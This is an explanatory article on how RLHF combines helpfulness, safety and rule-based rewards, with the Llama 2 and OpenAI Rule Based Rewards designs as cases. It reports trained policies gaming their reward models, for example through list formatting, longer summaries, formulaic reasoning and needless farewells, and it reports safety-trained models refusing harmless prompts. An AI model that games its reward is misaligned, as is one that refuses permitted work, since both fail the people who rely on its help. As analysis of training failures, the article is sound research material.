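# Combining separate helpfulness, safety and rule-based rewards in one training run

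## The 2016 proposal and two ways to read it

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Companies that build chat assistants apply it to language models that have already learned to predict text, to make their responses more useful and less harmful. The score, or reward, often has several components. One training run may use a model of what users find helpful, a model of what is safe, and written rules that a program or another language model checks. The training algorithm can only raise a single number, so developers also need an aggregation rule, such as a weighted sum, to turn the component scores into one combined reward per response.

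The hope that several rewards are safer than one predates chat assistants. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a long paper on accident risks in machine learning, raised it in four sentences. Whether several rewards are safer depends on what they measure, and the passage's wording and its one citation suggest different readings of what that is.

### How the training works

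The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes it in three steps. Contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a language model that gives a single score to a prompt and response. The difference between two responses' scores represents the log odds that a person would prefer one to the other. Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point gap means a person would prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time.

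The third step is reinforcement learning. The model being trained is now called the policy, because it acts as a rule for choosing responses. It receives a prompt and samples a response, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle needs no new human labels, so it is easy to repeat many thousands of times.

InstructGPT used an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization), which changes the policy in small steps and relies on a second network, the value function, to estimate what score to expect. A newer algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), does without that network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, gives the formula:

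advantage of a response = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four responses score 3, 1, 1 and 3, their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Adding ten points to all four scores would not change the advantages, because they depend only on how each response scores relative to the others. For that reason, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO.

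Both algorithms usually come with a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the policy's outputs drift from those of its starting model. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another.) InstructGPT's developers subtracted the penalty from the reward at each token, while the standard version of GRPO has it in the loss function. Either way the aim is roughly to maximise

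average reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use as their starting point. The best policy takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(reward/λ), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A large λ keeps the policy close to where it began, and a small λ lets the reward dominate.

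### What can go wrong

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while doing worse on what the designers intended. Amodei and colleagues illustrate it with an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes. The robot can get the maximum reward by closing its eyes, even though the office is still dirty.

In language models the problem often shows up as overoptimization, which is training on an imperfect reward past the point where a higher score means better responses. The reward model's score keeps rising while quality, as people would judge it, first improves and then declines. Suppose the reward model overrates one bad response by one point. In the exact solution above, with the KL penalty weight λ at 1, this error makes the response about 2.7 times as likely as it should be, relative to correctly scored ones. With λ at 0.2, the factor is about 148. Monteiro Paes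 and colleagues proved more generally that the damage from an imperfect reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/λ. A strong penalty therefore limits the damage, but it doesn't correct the error and it also limits real improvement.

### The passage and its citation

Amodei and colleagues list ten preliminary approaches to reward hacking, including capping the reward and deliberately planting vulnerabilities as trip wires. Under "Multiple Rewards", they suggest that a combination of rewards "may be more difficult to hack and more robust". Designers could implement the same mathematical function in different hardware, or choose several proxies for the same informal goal. They could then combine the scores by averaging, by taking the minimum or quantiles, or in some other way. Amodei and colleagues caution that some bad behaviours may "affect all the reward functions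 in a correlated manner".

For example, the cleaning robot's office could have a ceiling camera in addition to the robot's own, with the reward based on whichever camera detects more dirt. The robot could then no longer raise its reward by closing its eyes, but it could still do so by pushing dirt under a rug, where neither camera would detect it.

So far the passage describes redundancy, with several measurements of one thing. But its only citation (number 41 in the reference list) is to a handbook chapter on a different problem. *Multi-objective Optimization* (Deb, 2014) covers problems with "multiple conflicting objectives" and describes the classical method of scalarising them, or turning them into a single objective. Amodei and colleagues do not comment on the difference, and a four-sentence item is too short to support much interpretation. Their wording is a better guide to what they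 meant than the citation is. Present-day training with helpfulness, safety and rule-based rewards, however, looks much more like the problem in Deb's chapter.

### Several signals for one objective

Read literally, the 2016 item describes what is now called a reward model ensemble: several reward models that estimate the same quantity, with a rule for combining their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the first study of ensembles as a defence against overoptimization in RLHF. They trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds and used a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. Under PPO, taking the minimum of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from their mean, reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated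 it with no visible loss of performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times as large and lost performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful result with human preference data. Ensembles of five reward models again beat single ones, most clearly when each member had its own pretraining run, but they did not prevent five reward hacks that the researchers identified. Answers in list form made up about 8% of the human preference data and roughly half of the assistant's outputs after training with the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the passages they copied from the source. The ensemble members had all learned to overrate the same features, so averaging their scores did not correct the error. The researchers attribute this to training pushing the policy toward outputs far from the preference data, where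 all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

As of late 2026 that finding stands, and theory now supports it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average score approaches the policy one would get from the members' expected score. If that expected score equals the true reward, the ensemble removes the hacking in the limit. If the members share a bias, the ensemble converges to the bias. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the loss in numbers. For J judges whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of the mean score has variance

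σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

At a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than two. Afrin and Shihab also proved that the shared part of the error cannot be identified from the judges' scores alone, because the scores would be the same if true quality were a little higher for some responses and every judge's error correspondingly lower. Close agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Using judges from different developers does not guarantee independent errors either. Afrin and Shihab cite two 2025 papers, by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues, that documented correlated failures across large model families.

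Experiments in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) support this. They trained a small model on school mathematics and rewarded it according to how confidently an evaluator answered "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With a single evaluator, accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising. Averaging four evaluators (the model itself and three frozen models from other families) smoothed the reward curve but did not prevent the collapse, because the policy learned formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly. Showing the evaluator the true answer on 1% of prompts helped far more than adding the three extra evaluators.

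Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found another kind of shared error. They trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", and used language models as judges. Strict judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about these capitals, and the trained models then refused to give between 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. The policy learned the judges' shared mistake rather than finding a trick, so this is not quite hacking. It is still a warning for anyone who relies on a panel, because the loss did not show in overall accuracy or abstention rates.

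### One signal for each objective

On the other reading, which follows Deb's chapter, each component measures something different. The InstructGPT work shows why developers wanted this. Its single reward model had to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflicted when a user asked for something harmful. Labelers put helpfulness first in those cases during training, but the final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The researchers left the resulting design decisions to future work. Separate signals make the conflict explicit, and later developers, including Meta with Llama 2, used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

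This step changes the case for combining rewards. In an ensemble, every score equals the true quality plus that member's own error, so averaging keeps the quality and shrinks whatever errors the members do not share. A helpfulness score and a safety score do not measure a common quantity. Suppose an answer to a history question is fluent, well formatted and false. The helpfulness model may overrate it, and the safety model also gives it a high score, correctly, because it contains nothing dangerous. The safety score carries no information about the falsehood, so the combined reward does not penalize it. When scores measure different things, an objective may depend on only one of them, with no other score to offset its errors.

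The 2016 formulas also mean something different when applied to separate objectives. The minimum over an ensemble is the most pessimistic estimate of one quantity, while the minimum of helpfulness and safety is the score of whichever objective is doing worse, which depends on how the two scores are scaled. Coste and colleagues penalised disagreement within an ensemble because it is a sign of doubt, but helpfulness and safety scores often should disagree. For example, a proper refusal of a dangerous request should score low on helpfulness and high on safety, so penalising the disagreement would punish the policy for behaving well.

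Combining signals that measure different things also makes a new kind of failure possible. Even if every component scores every response accurately, a policy can raise its total reward by gaining a lot on an easy component while losing a little on a hard one. This is aggregation-induced reward hacking, which is caused by how meaningful components are combined. An ensemble of accurate reward models cannot fail this way, because its members all give their highest score to the same response.

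However, components that cover different subjects often also use different mechanisms, whereas the members of an ensemble share a mechanism and so can share its errors. Afrin and Shihab advise anyone measuring judges' shared error to use two outside references of different types, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge. Confident phrasing has no effect on a program that compares a number with the correct one. But components can correct each other only where they score the same behaviour. A safety reward model and a written rule about refusals can correct each other on refusals, but neither measures whether an essay is good.

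### How much hacking, and where

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, showed that it is too much to expect a combination of rewards to rule out hacking entirely. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite order by expected reward. If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

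Their example is again a cleaning robot, this time with three rooms. Suppose all three rooms matter equally, but the designer rewards only cleaning the attic. The robot then earns more reward by cleaning the attic than by cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the latter. Adding a second component, a reward for cleaning the bedroom, fixes this, because no choice of rooms that scores higher on the proxy reward is then worse for the owner.

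The fix fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on nine days in ten, averages 0.9 a day on the proxy, while one that cleans only the kitchen, every day, scores 0. The owner values them at 0.9 and 1, so the order is reversed. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in general, over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not help. Other unhackable pairs always exist for finite sets of policies, such as those that never randomise, but a language model samples its responses and training shifts their probabilities by small amounts, so its policies are not limited to a finite set.

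The theorem also applies to combined rewards, because a fixed aggregation rule turns any number of components into one number per response, and the result is itself a reward function. Unless that function ranks policies exactly as the designers would, or scores them all equally, some change to the policy will raise the reward but make the policy worse by the designers' standards.

The definition is strict. It counts a pair as hackable even if the harmful change is tiny or training would never come across it, and it treats an undiscovered excellent policy with a low proxy score in the same way as a bad policy with a high one. The paper acknowledges this, noting that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Because the result shows that nearly every combination can be hacked, the useful question is how much hacking a given combination permits, and where. The amount depends on the size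 of the errors and on how far the KL penalty lets the policy move. The first places to check are any objective that rests on one weak signal and the rates at which the aggregation rule lets the policy trade one component for another.

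## Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety

InstructGPT's single preference score didn't show how helpfulness and harmlessness were weighed against each other. In 2022 and 2023, several groups collected separate judgments of the two, and some, including the Llama 2 team, then trained a separate reward model for each.

### The tension between helpfulness and harmlessness

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They had some crowdworkers ask a language model for help with writing, planning and similar tasks, and pick the more helpful of two responses at each turn. They had others try to provoke harmful responses (red-teaming) and pick the more harmful one. The researchers then trained reward models on mixtures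 of the two datasets, from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%, with 42,000 comparisons in each mixture.

Reward models trained on only helpfulness data or only safety data did much worse than chance on the other kind, meaning they usually scored the worse response higher. For example, a model trained only for helpfulness tends to score a full answer above a refusal, even if the user wants help planning a bank robbery.

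Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness data largely fixed this, especially in large models. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness data from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Anthropic kept the datasets separate but trained its assistant with one reward model that had learned from both. The conflict also seems unusual, since adding comparisons of summaries to the mixture did not lower accuracy on anything.

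The tension came back during reinforcement learning. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the training data, while their helpfulness scores were still ordinary. Bai and colleagues think harmlessness was easier to learn. "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score on a red-teaming prompt, so the policy only has to recognise harmful requests. The data made this worse because red-teamers had picked the more harmful response, which taught the reward model what to avoid but not what an excellent response to a harmful request looks like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

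These policies satisfied an easy objective and neglected a hard one under a single reward model. Splitting the score in two makes this failure easier to notice, but did not cause it.

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's data, some for helpfulness, some for harmlessness and some for both. The models trained for both often did worse than the specialised ones, and even when they ranked two responses correctly, they scored them closer together. In one test, where the wrong response looked helpful but did not follow the instruction, the harmlessness models chose correctly 74% of the time, the helpfulness models 23% and the models trained for both 21%.

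Helpfulness and harmlessness shared nearly half of their most active neurons. When the researchers copied the activity of these shared neurons into a mixed model, its scores moved in opposite directions depending on whether the activity came from a helpfulness model or a harmlessness model. This is good evidence that the objectives interfere with each other in small reward models. Since Bai and colleagues found less conflict in larger ones, the interference may be much weaker in the models that companies use.

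### Separate questions for annotators

Splitting the score also makes the annotators' work easier. To say which of two responses is better overall, an annotator must decide how much a safety problem counts against a useful answer, and people will decide differently. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and warns of the legal risks, and the other is complete and well organised. The complete answer is more helpful and the refusal is safer, but annotators can record both judgments only if they are asked about helpfulness and safety separately.

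Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, compared separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness with a single overall preference. For the separate judgments, annotators checked each response against 14 categories of harm and then ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% on overall preference. Random guessing would produce about 50% agreement, so separate questions raised agreement from about 12 points above chance to between 17 and 19. The researchers also inspected a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

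It is harder to tell how much the cleaner labels improved the final policy. Training on the overall preferences with PPO made the policy more helpful but improved its harmlessness far less than Safe RLHF did. However, Safe RLHF also used a different training method, which adjusts the weight on harm during training to keep average harm below a limit, so the labels alone may not explain the difference. A follow-up, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), reports that separate judgments made models safer, but it has the same problem because it used ordinary RLHF with the overall preferences and Safe RLHF with the separate ones.

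### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta trained separate helpfulness and safety reward models for *Llama 2* (2023) because separate instructions were easier for annotators to follow and a single reward model might struggle to do well on both objectives. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons. For the safety part, annotators wrote prompts they thought would elicit unsafe behaviour, chose the safer response and also labelled which responses were safe.

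The next table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked in the same order as the annotators. The "clear" pairs are those in which annotators rated one response significantly better.

| Test data | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, all pairs | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Safety, clear pairs | 94.3 | 89.9 |
| Helpfulness, all pairs | 56.2 | 63.2 |
| Helpfulness, clear pairs | 64.6 | 80.7 |

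The overall figures look low because many pairs were nearly tied, and both models were close to chance on those. Each model did better than the other on its own subject. The helpfulness model scored only 1.7 points below the safety model on safety data, probably because its training data included some of the safety comparisons. The safety model, whose training mixture contained only 10% helpfulness data, scored 7 points below the helpfulness model on helpfulness data and not far above chance.

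These results give only limited support for the split, because Meta compared the two specialised models with each other and with other organisations' models, but not with a single model trained equally for both objectives. The two models also both started from Llama 2 chat models and had some training data in common, so they may share some errors, as the members of an ensemble do.

A separate safety model can also be trained so that a particular score marks the border between safe and unsafe, an advantage that ranking accuracy does not measure. Developers can then build a rule around that score. A reward model trained only on comparisons has no such cut-off, because it learns only differences between scores. Meta added a term to the safety model's training that used the annotators' safety labels. With a cut-off of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the added term raised the share of unsafe responses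 that the model caught from 73.0% to 90.4%.

### How Llama 2 joined the scores

Meta's rule starts by choosing one of the two scores for each response:

- if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe responses, use the safety score
- if the safety score is below 0.15, use the safety score
- otherwise, use the helpfulness score

On untagged prompts, the rule gives a response credit for helpfulness only if its safety score is at least 0.15. It never adds or averages the helpfulness and safety scores.

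The chosen score then goes through a logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), which turns a number between 0 and 1 into one without limits. A score of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.15 becomes about −1.7 and 0.98 becomes about 3.9. Next comes whitening, which normally means shifting and rescaling the values so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. Meta found that this made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the KL penalty, which is the last step:

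reward = whiten(logit(chosen score)) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The penalty weight β was 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for the larger ones.

At the 0.15 threshold, the safety model had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on Meta's safety test set. This means 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe ones. The misses matter only on untagged prompts, because on tagged prompts the safety score is used whatever its value.

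False alarms may be more common on ordinary prompts than the precision suggests. In Meta's safety data, about 44% of responses were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the model flagged about 5% of safe responses. If it made errors at the same rates on prompts where only 1% of responses are unsafe, about nine in ten of its flags would be wrong, and each wrong flag would replace a helpfulness score with a safety score below 0.15. The true false-alarm rate is probably lower, because ordinary prompts lead to fewer borderline responses. Still, the risk of false alarms is a reason to set the threshold low, even though doing so misses more unsafe responses.

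### What the formula rewards

The consequences below are deductions from the formula, not failures that Meta observed. The examples omit the KL penalty, and they also omit the logit and whitening because these do not change the order of scores within a batch.

| Prompt | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untagged | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Untagged | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
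| Untagged | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Untagged | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Tagged | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Tagged | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

In the first two rows, a response that the safety model flags gets a reward of 0.14, while an unflagged but nearly useless one gets 0.05, so training would favour the flagged response. This can happen only when the unflagged response has a helpfulness score below 0.15, so it is unlikely to matter much once the policy gives reasonable answers.

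The third and fourth rows show a more serious weakness. Once a response to an untagged prompt passes the threshold, making it safer doesn't increase its reward. A response with a safety score of 0.16 gets the same reward as one with 0.99 if they are equally helpful. The reward also jumps at the threshold, so the formula strongly favors making a risky answer just safe enough to pass. For a response with a helpfulness score of 0.90, raising the safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 raises the score the formula uses from 0.14 to 0.90.

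One of Meta's examples fits this pattern. A user asked how Ponzi schemes operate and how the masterminds set them up, and the response explained the steps. The safety model scored the response 0.21 and the helpfulness model scored it 0.98. If the prompt had no tag, the rule would use the helpfulness score, because 0.21 is above the safety threshold. Meta chose the example to show that the two models can disagree, and says it trained the final models not to produce similar unsafe responses. The example also shows how much the rule depends on tagging the right prompts.

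Tagged prompts have the opposite problem, because helpfulness never counts. In the last two rows, an almost useless response with a safety score of 0.99 beats a useful one with 0.95. Meta's published scores for responses to a request for comedy-roast jokes give a possible example. One response declined to write offensive jokes but offered two mild ones, and scored 0.91 for safety and 0.48 for helpfulness. Another declined and offered only general advice about humour, and scored 0.94 for safety and 0.41 for helpfulness. If the prompt were tagged, the rule would give the response without jokes the higher reward.

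The logit adds to this pressure because it stretches differences near the ends of the scale. Raising a score from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the reward about as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.84, so a policy that already gives very safe responses can still gain a lot by becoming more cautious. Meta's annotation guidelines push the other way by calling for responses that deal with the safety concern, explain the risks and add further information if possible. The safety model may have learned to reward some of this. But helpfulness can affect the reward on a tagged prompt only through the safety model, which ranked helpfulness data slightly better than chance.

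### What Meta observed

Meta's developers checked whether their rewards were drifting away from human preferences by comparing them with those from a more general reward model, trained on a range of open-source preference datasets. They saw no divergence, and suggest that repeated updates may have helped. Annotators supplied new comparisons every week, using responses from recent versions of the policy, and Meta retrained the reward models as the data came in. This kept the training data similar to the responses the policy was producing.

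This is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence that having two reward models helped, since updating a single reward model in the same way might have worked equally well. The check was also limited because Meta's reward models had learned partly from open-source preference data and could have shared errors with the general model. Other checks were more independent. Average reward scores rose with human annotators' quality ratings, and GPT-4 rated the final model above ChatGPT in more than 60% of comparisons, though by a smaller margin than Meta's own reward models did.

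Training also put fairly little optimization pressure on the piecewise rule. Up to the fourth version of the chat model, Meta used only rejection sampling, drawing several responses per prompt, keeping the one with the highest reward and fine-tuning on it. Meta then ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations, with 512 responses per batch, and used separate evaluations to decide when to stop. Regular updates do not always keep reward models accurate, either. Bai and colleagues also updated theirs roughly every week, and their policies improved, but crowdworkers' ratings still did not match the reward models' predictions.

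Meta's model refused more harmless prompts as the developers added safety data. They trained six versions with about 900,000 helpfulness examples and between zero and about 100,000 safety examples. More safety data improved the average safety score, while the average helpfulness score stayed the same. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts, but such refusals were much more common on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The average helpfulness score did not reflect the increase because the refusals were concentrated in this small class of prompts.

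### Later uses of the design

Meta did not keep the rule for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one reward model "covering different capabilities", which the developers used to select responses for fine-tuning. For preference training, they chose direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses without computing a reward for each new response. They also tried PPO, but DPO needed less computing power and performed better. These reasons concern the algorithm, so the change is not evidence that using two reward models had failed.

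A year later, Meta used separate models again and added a third. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined a helpfulness model and a safety model with one that predicts whether a user will react to a response with a heart emoji. The helpfulness and safety models had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the researchers tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for the third. At 0.3, heart reactions from real users rose by 28%, but the helpfulness score fell by 16% and the policy began to end conversations needlessly. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the policy said goodbye at every turn. It had learned to do this because users often give hearts to friendly farewells.

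The helpfulness model did not prevent this, probably because each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model did not score responses to the heart model's prompts. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is high, since they expect the helpfulness model to give a farewell a high score where it fits but not at every turn. They also relied on the safety model to offset the heart model's tendency to give proper refusals low scores, but safety scores still fell somewhat in both runs that used the heart model.

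Other researchers have kept Llama 2's idea of choosing the reward by type of prompt. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a moderation model's score for harmful prompts and a general preference model's score for harmless ones. This gave a better trade-off between safety and refusals than using the preference model for all prompts. The result tests splitting more directly than Meta's accuracy figures do, although the gain may come partly from the moderation model being a better judge of harm. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a safety model for harmful prompts and a refusal-detection model for benign ones. This penalizes over-refusal directly, which Llama 2's rule did not do.

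Two other designs bring helpfulness back into the reward on risky prompts. *SafeSearch* (2025), which trains models that search the web, penalizes unsafe responses to safety prompts and rewards safe ones more if they are more helpful. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) scores every response to a safety-related prompt for both safety and helpfulness, and combines the scores so that a response gets a high reward only if it is both safe and helpful. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as offering a safe alternative, so a policy that cannot safely answer a request can still get a higher reward than it would for a bare refusal.

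## Written safety rules as an added reward

A learned safety model infers the developers' policy from annotators' choices, so it can also pick up habits that nobody intended. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI, where some annotators ranking responses about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Fixing such a mistake often means relabelling old data or collecting more. The alternative is to write the policy down as rules, have a language model check each response against them, and add the result to the reward as a separate component.

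### Sparrow and GPT-4

DeepMind tried adding a reward based on written rules when training a dialogue agent called Sparrow. For *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules, including bans on threats, stereotypes and financial advice. They showed participants one rule at a time, asked them to lead the agent into breaking it, and recorded whether it did. They used these conversations to train a rule model, which takes a dialogue and a rule and estimates the probability that the agent broke the rule. A separate preference model, trained on people's choices between responses, measured helpfulness.

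The combined reward was the preference score plus the average score over the rules, with some programmed rewards for valid and concise responses. The two models' scores had different ranges, so the researchers normalised them before adding them.

Training on the preference score alone produced responses that raters liked much more than the original prompted model's, but it also increased rule violations. Adding the rule score reduced violations, as did adding adversarial conversations to the training prompts, and doing both reduced them the most. When people tried to make the final agent break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations.

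Sparrow did not improve on the rules about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules, out of concern for the raters' well-being. They also suspect that many of the people who supplied preference data had never seen the rules and sometimes chose responses that broke them. If so, the preference score would sometimes have favoured responses that the rule score penalised. Averaging over the rules may also have weakened the rule score, because a response that clearly breaks one of the 23 rules and follows the rest loses only about 4% of the score's range before normalisation.

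Sparrow's rule model needed thousands of conversations labelled by people, but for GPT-4, OpenAI used a prompted language model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes "rule-based reward models", which are copies of GPT-4 that are given a response and a written rubric and assign the response to a category. One rubric has four categories: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (such as rambling), disallowed content, and a safe response that does not refuse. OpenAI rewarded refusing requests for harmful content and answering prompts known to be safe, so the same reward models could discourage both unsafe answers and over-refusal.

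OpenAI knew that the ordinary reward model sometimes gave the wrong behaviour a higher score, so it rewrote some of that model's conflicting training data and computed weights for the rule score that would "overcome undesired preferences". GPT-4 complied with requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. The two models differed in many other ways, so this figure is weak evidence of the rules' effect.

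### How Rule Based Rewards score a response

In 2024, Mu and colleagues published a full version of the method, with a formula and comparisons. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* presents it as a way to avoid extensive human data collection. According to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI has used the method since GPT-4's launch, including for GPT-4o mini.

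The method starts from a content policy, which defines unsafe requests, and a behaviour policy, which states how the model should respond to each kind. The experiments covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Some requests require a hard refusal, a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Requests about self-harm require a soft refusal, which also acknowledges the user's feelings and encourages them to seek help. The model should comply with everything else, including harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as classifying a hateful text.

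The researchers broke these policies down into 21 propositions, yes-or-no statements about a response such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". They had noticed that language models answer narrow questions like these more accurately than they rate a response against a whole policy. The grader, a language model fine-tuned only for helpfulness, reads the prompt, the response, a proposition and a few examples, then answers yes or no. The method uses the probabilities the grader gives to "yes" and "no" to estimate how likely the proposition is to be true.

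Propositions also combine into five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". The method calculates the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions, then rescales the results so that the five probabilities sum to one. The table applies a few of the propositions to a request for instructions on making a bomb.

| Response | Apologises | Refuses | Judgmental | Disallowed content | Class | Target rank |
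|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short apology and a statement that the model can't help | Yes | Yes | No | No | Ideal | 1 |
| A refusal that calls the request reprehensible | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unacceptable | 2 |
| Instructions for making the bomb | No | No | No | Yes | Disallowed | 3 |

The total reward for a response is

total reward = reward model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where each φ is the estimated probability of a proposition or class and each w is its weight. A hard refusal has 20 of these features, a soft refusal 23 and compliance 18.

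The reward model in this formula was trained only on helpfulness comparisons, none of which involved an unsafe request. The researchers plotted its scores on prompts that called for a refusal and found no separation between good refusals, bad refusals and disallowed content, so the rule score had to rank these responses by itself.

### Fitting the weights

To find the weights, the researchers had a language model write four responses to each safety prompt. For a prompt that called for a hard refusal, they might ask for one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the disallowed content. The rules then gave the target ranking without any human labels. For each pair in which response a should rank above response b, the loss is

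loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of b − total reward of a)

This is a hinge loss, which is zero if a leads by at least one point and otherwise equals the shortfall. Fitting minimizes the average loss by adjusting only the weights and leaves the reward model unchanged.

Here is an example with invented scores for the three responses above.

| Response | Reward model score | Rule score after fitting | Total reward |
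|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Judgmental refusal | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Bomb instructions | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

The reward model alone ranks the responses in exactly the wrong order, with losses of 1.5, 2.5 and 2.0 on the three pairs. After fitting, each response scores more than a point above the next, so all three losses are zero.

With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to improve the grader's prompts. The researchers also fine-tuned the policy on the ideal responses before reinforcement learning.

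### Results

Mu and colleagues compared three policies of roughly GPT-4's size, all trained with PPO. The first had only helpfulness data. The second used a reward model that had also learned from human safety data. For that data, experienced annotators rated four responses to each safety prompt on a scale from 1 to 7. The third used the rules. Members of the research team then judged the responses without knowing which policy had produced them.

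| Training | Not unsafe (%) | Not over-refusing (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.64 | 98.13 | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.00 | 84.70 | 91.7 |
| Rule-based | 97.27 | 97.01 | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it is high only if both are high. The rule-based policy has the best balance, but the "not unsafe" column makes both it and the helpful-only policy look safer than they were on harmful requests, because most of the prompts were harmless and only 70 called for a refusal. The percentages and their standard errors are consistent with about 330 responses per policy, with 9 unsafe responses from the rule-based policy and 21 from the helpful-only policy. If all the unsafe responses were to those 70 prompts, the rule-based policy failed on about 13% of them and the helpful-only policy on 30%.

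F1 also weights unsafe responses and needless refusals equally. By the same arithmetic, the policy trained on human safety data gave about 33 more needless refusals and 9 fewer unsafe responses than the rule-based policy. A developer who thought one unsafe response was worse than four needless refusals would choose the human data, at least for this mix of prompts.

Adding the rule score also improved two reward models that already had safety training. It cut over-refusals by 16% with the model trained on human safety data. With the model trained on outdated safety data, it cut them by 10% and made the policy safer. In these runs the rules corrected errors in the reward model, since the rules and the reward model both scored refusals.

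### Weaker graders and missing parts

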